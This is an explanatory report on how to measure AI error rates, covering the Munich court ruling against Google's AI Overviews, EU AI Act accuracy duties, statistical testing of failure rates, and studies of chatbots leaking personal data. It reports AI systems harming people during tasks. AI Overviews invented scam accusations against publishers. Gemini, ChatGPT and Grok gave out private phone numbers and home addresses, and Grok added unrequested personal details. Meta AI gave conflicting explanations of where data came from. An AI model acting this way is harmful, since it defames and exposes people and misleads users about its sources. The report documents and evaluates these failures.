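If a tool makes errors in 10% of uses and 95% of those errors are caught, 5 errors per 1,000 uses go uncaught. If another tool makes errors in 2% of uses but only half are caught, 10 go uncaught. The less accurate tool is safer here because its mistakes are easier to see. A program that runs but pays the wrong amount can do more harm than one that fails to run, because the wrong payments may continue for months.

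Bajaj gives some evidence that serious failures often go unnoticed at first. The paper classifies 36 failures from court records, regulators' files, company reports and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no alarm went off, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. This percentage can't be applied to all errors because the collection includes only failures that became public. It leaves out failures that nobody ever discovered and routine ones that staff fixed the same day.

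The clinical study comes closer to measuring the errors that a particular check would miss. The multi-step search cut high-risk errors to 10.3%, from 12.0% with the question alone, but dangerous errors made with high confidence stayed at 8.0%. So nearly all of the improvement came from errors where the model's answers varied, which asking again might have exposed. The single search reduced both kinds, so someone who checks answers by asking again would probably be safer with it, although it gave fewer right answers overall.

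This standard identifies the errors that cause harm, but it is the easiest one to apply too leniently. To count uncaught errors, a company has to thoroughly check a random sample of the answers that everyone accepted, because it can't count them from complaints or alarms. Alert volunteers in a trial may also catch a larger share of errors than everyday users would. Catching each error also takes work, which fell to the court and the opposing lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*.

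### Responsibility for each statement

All of the standards so far can allow harmful errors if they are rare enough. A person harmed by one has good reason to object, because they may have gained nothing from the thousands of correct answers. A newspaper that prints a false accusation can't defend itself by pointing out that the rest of the page was accurate. On this view, whoever offers the tool should be responsible for each harmful statement it makes, however accurate it is on average.

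A regional court in Munich took this position on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (LG München I, 2026). Its judgment, dated 28 May 2026, concerned a complaint by two related publishing companies. In January, someone had searched for one company's name together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview answered that yes, the company was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and unexpected bills for services such as company listings, supposedly agreed in phone calls that had never taken place. It also linked the publishers to unrelated firms. The main source it displayed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

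The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later versions of the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does, and that German law made it responsible only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. It pointed to real complaints from the publishers' customers and said the text no longer appeared. It also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

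PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's three reasons for denying Google host privilege. First, the overview presented the material in its own words and structure, so it went beyond a list of results. Second, it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Third, if Google were not responsible, the victims would have nobody to hold to account, because the owners of the linked pages had never made those claims.

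The court distinguished this case from earlier rulings that protect ordinary search. A search engine can't investigate every page it lists, but Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. People also need search results to use the internet, but they don't need the overviews. The court held that an author remains responsible for a statement even if readers can use links to disprove it. It added that the feature would lose much of its advertised benefit if users had to check every link.

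The court rejected part of the publishers' request but ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay 80% of the court costs. The order didn't require proof that Google was at fault, and it awarded no damages. Because the publishers had complained, the court left open whether Google must check a statement before anyone complains. The ruling therefore doesn't require AI Overviews to be free of errors from the start.

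Google's reply relied on a very different standard from the court's. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily to ensure that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information" (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). That may be true, but it is a claim about overall accuracy, and the court had ruled on particular statements. Google said it would appeal, so the judgment was not final. No appeal decision appears to have followed yet, and *Germany*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the order as in force.

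Critics can object that no provider could meet this standard at scale. If a service gave a billion answers a day and one in a million defamed someone, it would defame a thousand people a day. A provider liable for every such answer may stop answering questions about possible scams, even when a true warning would save someone money. Google told the court that such liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that Google had offered no evidence for this.

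The objection is strong against a demand for zero errors, but a provider can be responsible for its errors without having to prevent them all. It can correct a false statement when someone reports it and, where the law provides for damages, pay for the harm. Having to pay for harm to strangers also fixes a weakness in the cost rule, because it gives the provider a reason to check answers that its users wouldn't bother to check.

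### What the EU's AI Act requires

The publishers could not use European data-protection law, which protects people, not companies. They also could not rely on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Munich court noted that the parts of the Act that already applied only let them complain to the regulator. The Act's accuracy duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness, rank job applicants or decide which emergency patients to treat first. A general assistant that answers a voter's question would not normally be in this group.

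Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. Under Article 9, the provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance to suit its intended purpose. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them.

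The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate. No authority, in the EU or elsewhere, appears to have set a general numerical limit on how often a language model may be wrong. The limits for aircraft and emergency shutdowns apply to particular functions whose failure has known consequences, but the same language model may be used to draft an email or explain a pension rule, so the consequences of an error vary.

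The organisation that offers the tool therefore has to choose an acceptable failure rate for each use. The most useful figure to limit is the rate of serious errors that remain after every check, because that rate multiplied by the loss per error gives the expected harm. Comparing the tool with the alternative can then show whether that harm is worth accepting. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. A hospital that chose between the two search methods in the clinical study by accuracy alone would pick the multi-step search, and would get more high-risk errors and more dangerous answers given with high confidence.

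## How much testing it takes to show a failure rate

An organisation that sets a limit on serious errors also has to show that its tool stays within that limit. A benchmark score is rarely enough to show this, because it measures the share of right answers on questions that the benchmark's makers chose. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability has to predict how often a tool will fail for particular users under stated conditions.

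### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

Hard or suspicious cases work best for finding faults that developers can fix, but estimating how often a tool will fail in use requires cases like the ones users will bring. Zhao compares fault-finding to driving lessons, in which the instructor repeats whatever the learner finds difficult, and estimating the failure rate to the driving test. Most hard benchmarks are closer to fault-finding.

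Counting faults doesn't measure reliability either, because a program with hundreds of obscure faults can be more reliable than one with two faults that often cause failures. In E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults were so obscure that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 100/5,000, or 0.02, failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

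How often a fault causes trouble depends on the operational profile, the mix of tasks and conditions that a tool meets in actual use, with their frequencies. If $P(x)$ is the share of uses that involve task $x$, and $f(x)$ is the probability that the tool fails at it, then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

Zhao cites a study in which OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If someone asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, the model would answer about 87% correctly. With the proportions reversed, the same model would answer about 59% correctly.

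The profile should include the different ways people phrase a request, because a language model may answer two versions of the same question differently. In a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, changing only the format of the prompts changed an old Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure compares the best and worst formats, so it doesn't show how often real users would encounter such a large difference.

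A measured failure rate also depends on how failure is defined and how accurately failures are judged. Changing the definition can change the rate many times over, as it did for the financial questions in Saturn's test. Judges, whether human or automatic, also make mistakes, and these can outnumber rare failures, just as errors in answer keys can. Suppose a tool fails in 1 use out of 1,000, and a judge catches every failure but wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures. The measured rate will be about 11 in 1,000, and about 10 of those 11 will be the judge's errors.

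A measured failure rate, like a calibrated cut-off, applies to one version of the service and one group of users. For Zhao, that version includes the model, its hidden instructions, the retrieval system, the filters and the software that routes requests. A change in how the judge marks answers can also make old results less relevant.

### How many clean tests a limit requires

Suppose a tool passes $n$ tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

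$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small rates, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The strictest limit in Bajaj's proposal is less than one failure in 1,000 uses, and a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that a tool meets it. For the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years. Engineers who need to show such low rates also have to rely on other evidence, such as analysis of the design and backup systems.

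A single failure raises the number considerably. The table gives the approximate number of tests needed to support each limit with 95% confidence:

| Limit | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 240 | 390 |
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 950 | 1,550 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 |

The developer has to choose one of these columns before testing starts, because someone who keeps testing until the numbers look good gets several chances to pass by luck.

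A tool that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half of what the limit allows, the tool will get through 3,000 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. It would pass the larger test, which permits three failures, about 46% of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer needs either a much bigger test or a tool far better than the limit requires.

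The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a team reaches 3,000 tests by asking 300 questions ten times each, and the tool gets each question either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. The repeats add no information, so the team has effectively run 300 tests, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. Tests can also be related in less obvious ways, such as using the same fetched documents or coming from the same conversation.

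Zhao gives an example of a full claim about an assistant that answers customers' billing questions. Each test is a whole conversation about a disputed bill. A conversation counts as a serious failure if the assistant gives materially wrong advice, discloses private account details or falsely reports that it has resolved the dispute. The company will accept the tool only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. In the invented results, the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the tool yet. The true rate may still be below 2.5%, and a larger test might show that it is.

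### Small rates over many steps and many requests

A failure rate for single answers can look low and still be too high for longer work. If an assistant gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, and the task has 20 steps, the chance of getting all of them right is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$$

To finish 95% of such tasks without an error, the assistant would need to get about 99.74% of the steps right. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the assistant or its user fixed half the errors, the 67% would rise to 82%.

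In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. To estimate the rate, Broadwater ran 90 safety and security prompts 100 times each on four models at a temperature of zero. A standard test would have run each prompt one to three times. If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, three attempts have a 97% chance of missing the problem, and 100 attempts have a 37% chance.

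The next table gives the expected failures per 100,000 requests for two of the models, Google's small Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also a failure to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma produces more than four times as many failures as GPT-OSS under the first definition, eleven times as many under the second, and two and a half times as many under the third. These figures are for requests like those in the test, which came from a benchmark of risky prompts. If 1% of a service's requests were like these, 100,000 requests would produce about 54 harmful answers from Gemma and 13 from GPT-OSS.

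Broadwater found that the estimates changed little after 20 to 50 attempts per prompt. That may be enough for models that fail several times in a hundred, but it is far too few for rare failures. If a prompt fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, 50 attempts will produce no failures 95% of the time.

### Humanity's First Exam

Repeated testing has also changed how reliable the best current models appear. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of easy questions from Google DeepMind and other teams at Google. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

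The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The prompts in 79 of the families include an image. The team gave every prompt to 18 models six times, with no search or other tools, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the answers against a reference.

If $c$ of the six answers to a prompt are right, then

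$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c}{6}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}4} = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass^4 is the chance that four attempts, picked at random from the six made on a prompt, are all correct. It is 100% if all six are correct, 33% if five are, 7% if four are, and zero otherwise. Family pass^4 multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four prompts in a family, so it is the chance that all 16 attempts succeed. One wrong answer among a family's 24 lowers pass@1 to 96% and family pass^4 to 33%.

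The table gives the averages for the top five models and two others:

| Model | One attempt | All 4 attempts at a prompt | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
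| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five are right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they get all 16 attempts right in only 85.8% of families.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in a few prompts. If it had an independent 97.8% chance of success on every attempt, it would get all 16 right about 70% of the time, but it does so 92.4% of the time. Its scores for one attempt and for four are almost equal, so it gets nearly every prompt either right every time or wrong every time, and asking it again would rarely expose an error. Flash-Lite's score drops by 16 points between one attempt and four, so many of its errors occur on some attempts but not others.

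Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models seldom lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it consistently. They point out that the top models get at least one of the 16 attempts right in essentially every family. That standard is very easy to meet, since a model can always fail three of the four prompts and still meet it. They also estimate that about half of the shortfall in family pass^4, averaged across models, comes from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. Those failures look more like an inability to handle that particular prompt than like inconsistency.

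A model that answered one prompt correctly could still fail on a similar one. Among the top 12 models, most families of four similar prompts with any failure had exactly one problem prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, so a user who compared several models might have gotten the same wrong answer from them.

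The team used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed about 73% of them to misreading an image. A second model attributed 72% to the same cause. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped little with images. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its family pass^4 from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

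To check that the tasks were easy, four people attempted each original prompt once, with pen and paper but no calculator or search. They were right 80.3% of the time across all 315 candidates and 90.8% of the time on the 136 originals in the final benchmark. The team kept only families whose original prompt at least three of the four people solved, which raised the second figure.

On single attempts, the best models did better than a person working alone. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 attempts right. If people's errors were independent and equally likely on every attempt, they would manage it about 21% of the time, so the models' 85.8% is no evidence that the models are less consistent than people. People did best on vision and worst on mathematics and language, while the models did worst on vision. This helps with checking, because a person can often see at a glance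 that a model has miscounted the mugs in a picture.

The team chose prompts that models had failed, so the scores are not failure rates for everyday use. An original prompt qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and the variants had to pass a similar test with seven models. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the team did not write prompts to target them. But the team used answers from models in the results for the later quality audit and to choose which variant to drop from each family, so those models' mistakes partly shaped the final set. Questions like these may make up a much smaller share of ordinary use, or a larger share for someone who mostly asks about pictures.

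### Answers that change from day to day

Repeating a question six times in a row won't show how answers change when the service or its sources change. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives the first results of a longer test. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then scored repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They checked whether each answer was accurate, up to date, open about its sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic questions, and whether it stayed materially the same over time.

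Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims linked to the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated information as current, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer.

A user who asked on a day when the model answered well would have seen no sign of these problems. The change could come from random sampling, different search results or a model update, and an outsider usually can't tell which. Testing over several weeks at least gives each cause a chance to affect the answers.

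The test is stronger evidence that chatbots' answers change than of how often they are wrong. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but those answers would still cover only 22 questions. Even if the 22 were a random sample of the questions people ask, and a chatbot answered all of them correctly every day, the upper bound on the share of questions it gets wrong would be about 13%.

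### What 20 or 50 good answers tell one user

Most users will never run 3,000 tests, but they do build up experience. After 20 good answers to separate, typical questions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. After 50 it is about 6%. The table shows how often tools with different failure rates would produce such a run:

| True failure rate | 20 good answers in a row | 50 good answers in a row |
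|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | Almost never |
| 5% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% |

Twenty good answers are therefore enough to rule out a very poor tool. Fifty make a failure rate of 5% unlikely, but they do little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. That may be enough testing for drafting an email, but not for deciding a drug dose.

An answer counts as good only if the user would have noticed an error. If the user notices half of all errors, 50 answers with no visible problem put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 12% instead of 6%. A user can learn more by asking questions from their own work whose answers they already know, or by thoroughly checking a random sample of answers, than by counting answers that looked right.

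The test questions also need to resemble the ones the user cares about. Fifty good answers about cooking are little evidence that a model will be right about pension rules, and asking the same question 50 times is closer to running one test than 50. When the company releases a new model, the old count becomes weaker evidence, but a user can still give it some weight if the new version seems to work in much the same way.

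A user can learn more from one failure than from many successes. If a tool fails once in 1,000 uses, a user has only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure in their first 50 uses. A user who does see one that early has fairly good evidence that the tool's failure rate on their kind of question is above 1 in 1,000, but 50 successes are far too few to show that the rate is below that. The same reasoning doesn't work for a failure a stranger posted online. If a million people each use such a tool 50 times, about 49,000 of them will see at least one failure, and the people who post about it are not a random sample.

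## Whether personal details in an answer were memorised, looked up or guessed

Repeated testing can show how often an assistant gives out a stranger's phone number, but not where the number came from. The source matters to the stranger because a memorised number stays in the model until the company changes or replaces the model, while a number looked up on a web page is also available to anyone else who finds the page. A guessed number may not be recorded anywhere.

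### Four routes to one address

A personal detail is memorised if the model stored it from its training text, and looked up if retrieval supplied a page containing it. It is inferred if the model worked it out from clues about the person. It is guessed if the model produced a string in the right format without any information about the person.

Suppose a user asks for the email address of Maria Lind at a firm called Norvik, and the assistant answers maria.lind@norvik.example. The user can't tell from the address alone whether it was memorised, looked up or guessed. It may have appeared in hundreds of emails in the training text, or on a staff page that the software has just fetched. The model may also have inferred it from the name in the question, because many firms build addresses from first and last names. Even if the user invented Maria Lind as a test, the model could give the same address,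 and it might belong to a real employee.

Models can infer much more than addresses. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) discusses an online comment whose writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, pays 28 for snacks and karak (a spiced tea), mentions an Islamic prayer time, and remembers watching the Asian Games after school in 2010. The writer never states a country, age or religion, but the clues suggest a Muslim in Qatar aged 28 to 33.

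Some of these inferences are weak. A child aged 10 to 15 in 2010 would be 26 to 31 in 2026, and the paper bases its guess that the writer is male on the tea and snacks. The team tested ten open models on 525 invented conversations, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

### What a user can observe

Each route tends to leave some signs, but other routes can produce the same ones:

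| Origin | What a user may notice | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The same detail in several new chats, with web search turned off | A guess also repeats if the model strongly favours certain digits |
| Looked up | A link to a page that contains the detail | The model may have known the detail already |
| Inferred | Strong clues in the question or the supplied text | The model may also have memorised the detail |
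| Guessed | A different detail on each try, and no trace of any of them online | A model may recall a memorised detail only sometimes, and its source may have gone offline |

Asking the assistant where a detail came from doesn't help. When Smethurst asked Meta AI, it gave him several conflicting explanations. Users of ChatGPT or Gemini can't see the company's logs, which would show whether the software fetched a page, or search the training text, which would show whether it contained the detail.

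Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a retrieval system holds a particular document. Makhlouf and colleagues gave one part of a text and measured how closely its reply matched the full text. This separated texts in the system's database from others with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.90, depending on the collection.

It is harder to tell whether a model was trained on a particular passage. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods for doing this on passages containing email addresses. Most AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.60, so even with the exact passage, the methods did little better than guessing.

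### Counting real addresses

Researchers usually measure memorisation by prompting a model many times and comparing its replies with its training text. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues used this approach to show that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce passages it had trained on, including one person's contact details. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. More recently, researchers have studied how many apparent leaks are real.

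Makhlouf and colleagues tested seven open models whose training text included the Enron emails, about half a million messages from a collapsed American energy company. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear both in the original emails and in the models' training text. In each run, one model answered 5,000 prompts. The team then counted every distinct string that looked like an email address or phone number, and how many of these were on the list.

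When prompted with ordinary sentences that led up to a contact detail, GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were on the list. It also wrote 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, of which 15 were on the list. Counting every string that looked like an email address as a leak would have given about sixty times the verified number.

The highest shares came from prompts that contained only the empty form of an email, with no names or text from any real message:

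| Model | Strings that looked like email addresses | Found in the Enron training text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 379 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6,382 | 263 | 4.1% |
| GPT-J-6B | 4,963 | 374 | 7.5% |

The 374 figure is an average over three runs. It is a minimum for real addresses, because the team checked only Enron addresses and the training text contained others. But it can't be taken as a count of memorised addresses, because, according to the paper, a model can also produce a real address by following a common pattern such as first name, last name and company.

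### Repetition, size and context

Details that appeared many times in the training text came out far more often. The table combines all 63 runs and gives the share of listed details that at least one run produced:

| Times in the training text | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14 to about 50 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
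| More | 26.9% | 26.3% |

An address in an email signature can reach the last row quickly, because every message and every quoted reply repeats it.

The rates barely change between one and five appearances, as would be expected from lucky guesses. If a company's phone numbers share their first six digits, a model that has learned those digits has only 10,000 endings to choose from, and many of them belong to employees. If luck accounts for 1.5% of all the listed phone numbers, that would be about 410 of the 1,091 that the team recovered. A similar estimate for email addresses, at 0.3%, gives about 260 of 1,843. These estimates are rough, since guesses may also favour common names and numbers, but the steep rise for details seen dozens of times is hard to explain without memorisation.

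Larger models also reproduced more real addresses. The four Pythia models had the same design and training text but different sizes. With the empty email form, the number of real addresses per run rose from 1 to 6, 88 and 263 as the models grew from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The third influence is how much of the prompt matches the training text. Millions of numbers follow the words "call me on", but only one may follow the exact twelve words that precede a particular person's number. When Makhlouf and colleagues began their prompts with twelve words from real training emails, GPT-J-6B produced 180 real phone numbers per run, compared with 76 for the empty form. The real text made little difference for email addresses (413 compared with 374). However, a longer passage can also contain part of the answer.

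### When the prompt gives the answer away

Luo and colleagues argue that many reported leaks are really completions of hints in the prompt. They measure a hint by finding the longest unbroken piece of the personal detail that also appears in the prompt, and dividing its length by the length of the whole detail:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{longest shared piece}}{\text{length of the detail}}$$

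Suppose a prompt includes a firm's fax number, and its first nine digits match the firm's eleven-digit phone number. The overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. A model that completes the phone number has had to supply only two digits. (For email addresses, the team calculates the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @ sign and averages them by length.)

The team tested three open multilingual models on web text in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded a detail in its training text, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18.

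The success rate was close to zero for email addresses with an overlap below 0.5. The paper also reports that every correct phone number had a high overlap, but its appendix lists an English number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. These exceptions are better candidates for memorisation than the hundreds of other successes.

The model did even worse when it had to supply an email address from the owner's name, succeeding 172 times, or in about 0.06% of attempts. More than 80% of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses, most of which closely matched the owner's name. It produced only 12 correct phone numbers, all Russian, and in each case the prompt included an email address that contained the digits.

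The best evidence for the paper's argument comes from 16,826 contact records that were not in the training text. At the same level of overlap, the model completed these records about as often as those it was trained on. Since it can't have memorised the records it never saw, most of its successes with strong hints can be explained without memorisation.

Finally, the team asked for lists of contact details without naming anyone. In 640,000 replies to each kind of request, the 13-billion-parameter model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, a success rate of about 0.3% for each, which Luo and colleagues call negligible.

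### Whether the two studies conflict

Makhlouf and colleagues count how many real people's details a model outputs, whoever those people are, while Luo and colleagues mostly test whether a model can produce one particular person's details and whether memorisation is the reason.

Expressing the counts as percentages removes much of the apparent conflict. A run that produces 374 Enron addresses recovers 0.4% of those on the list. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J-6B on the Enron emails, and it completed 333 addresses (0.95%) when given the text that preceded them. Given only names, it succeeded 28 times (0.21%). Someone looking for a particular employee's address will usually fail, even though a model can reveal several hundred people's addresses in total.

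The results without hints are harder to reconcile. An empty email form contains no part of anyone's address, so its overlap is zero, but GPT-J-6B still produced one distinct real address for every 13 replies. The larger multilingual model produced one for every 4,600. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because new addresses get harder to find as replies accumulate. But even the full 315,000 outputs in the Enron study, most of them from much smaller models, contained one distinct address for every 170 outputs.

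The most likely explanation is the training text, because Enron's emails constantly repeat the same addresses and an empty email form resembles the start of the messages the models trained on. The form strongly indicates what kind of document to continue, even though it contains no hint of the address. When the prompts were ordinary sentences instead, GPT-J-6B's count fell from 374 to 114. The conclusion that leaks without hints are negligible therefore holds for the multilingual models but not for GPT-J-6B and Enron.

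Neither method fully separates memorisation from inference. Measuring overlap with the prompt misses hints that the model itself generates. A model might continue an empty form with a sender's name and then build an address from that name. Makhlouf and colleagues could test for this by checking how often the models produce genuine Enron addresses that were missing from their training text.

Luo and colleagues' method can also undercount memorisation, because it leaves out details that are easy to infer, such as Maria Lind's address, which a model may have memorised as well. Whether the model memorised her address or inferred it, the answer reveals something she may want to keep private.

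### From old models to current products

All these models are old and much smaller than those behind current assistants, and their makers trained them only to continue text. Memorisation rises with size, so larger models may memorise more. But companies can remove repeated passages and personal data before training, and an assistant can refuse a request. Nasr and colleagues extracted memorised text from ChatGPT, so assistant training doesn't necessarily erase it, though the version they tested is long out of date.

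The rates in these studies therefore can't be applied to Gemini or ChatGPT. But the effects of repetition and of hints in the prompt probably carry over, because both follow from training a model to predict the next token. Nobody outside the companies can verify this properly without the training text. Current assistants also search the web, which the models tested could not do.

### Phone numbers from Gemini and ChatGPT

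*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes a software developer in Israel who received customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. The case appeared in Eileen Guo's MIT Technology Review article of 13 May 2026 on chatbots that give out real phone numbers. Such calls are good evidence that a chatbot is giving out someone's number, but they don't show how it got the number. Novak calls it an assumption that the number comes from training text.

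Experts disagree about why Gemini and ChatGPT gave out the phone number of Fernando, a Spanish engineer, as that of several businesses. He has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), which summarises a report in El País. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may have entered the training text from commercial web pages. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have made it up, because they favour some digits over others. Google also suggested that the models had hallucinated the number.

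A model's preference for some digits over others could explain much of the repetition. A Spanish mobile number has nine digits. Suppose a model always starts with the same digit as Fernando's number, then has a 40% chance of choosing the matching digit at each of the other eight places. It would produce his full number about once in 1,500 tries, compared with once in 100 million if all digits were equally likely at those eight places.

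The enquiries also ranged from laser treatment to car washing, which a single former owner of the number would hardly explain, but a business directory or a sample number copied across many websites might explain it. A Google search for the number found nothing, so the models are less likely to have looked it up, but they could have trained on a page that has since disappeared. Fernando told Pérez Colomé that the repeated contacts made him doubt the number was a hallucination.

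Novak's test produced clearer evidence of a source. He asked five chatbots for his phone number, and ChatGPT gave one he had used for many years but no longer had, warning that it might be out of date. It also gave his old address. Both details appear in a PDF of a public records request he made in 2016. A guess would be unlikely to match two details in one obscure document, so ChatGPT almost certainly copied them. Novak thinks it found the PDF by searching. That is likely, but the match alone doesn't rule out memorisation. When he asked for a number in California, ChatGPT gave him one for a different Matt Novak.

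Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give Novak's private number, even though he pressed some of them. But Gemini correctly named him as the owner of another number, which he gives out freely. The test covered one journalist with a long public record, so it shows what these products can do but not how often they do it.

### Home addresses from Grok

In the most direct test of home addresses, Futurism asked the free web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, about 33 people who were not public figures (Harrison Dupré, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*). The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) dates the first press coverage to early December 2025, but it relies on news reports rather than a separate test.

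| What Grok returned | People |
|---|---|
| Current home address | 10 |
| Former home address | 7 |
| Correct work address | 4 |
| Details of other people | 12 |

Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses that nobody had requested. It refused outright only once. (The four groups already add up to 33, so at least one reply must have been counted twice or the refusal placed in one of them.)

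Ten out of 33 is about 30%, but with so few people the true rate for similar names could be from about 17% to 47%. Harrison Dupré doesn't explain how Futurism chose the names, so the result can't be extended to the whole population. The result is still strong evidence that Grok could reveal where private people lived at the time. xAI did not reply to Futurism's request for comment.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests from Futurism. *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, from the American privacy organisation EPIC, reports that these three and Meta AI also refused a request for "someone's home address", at least at first. That is a much weaker test, because the request named nobody. Grok later refused to give Novak's phone number, which may mean that xAI had tightened its rules, but he was one person asking for a different kind of detail.

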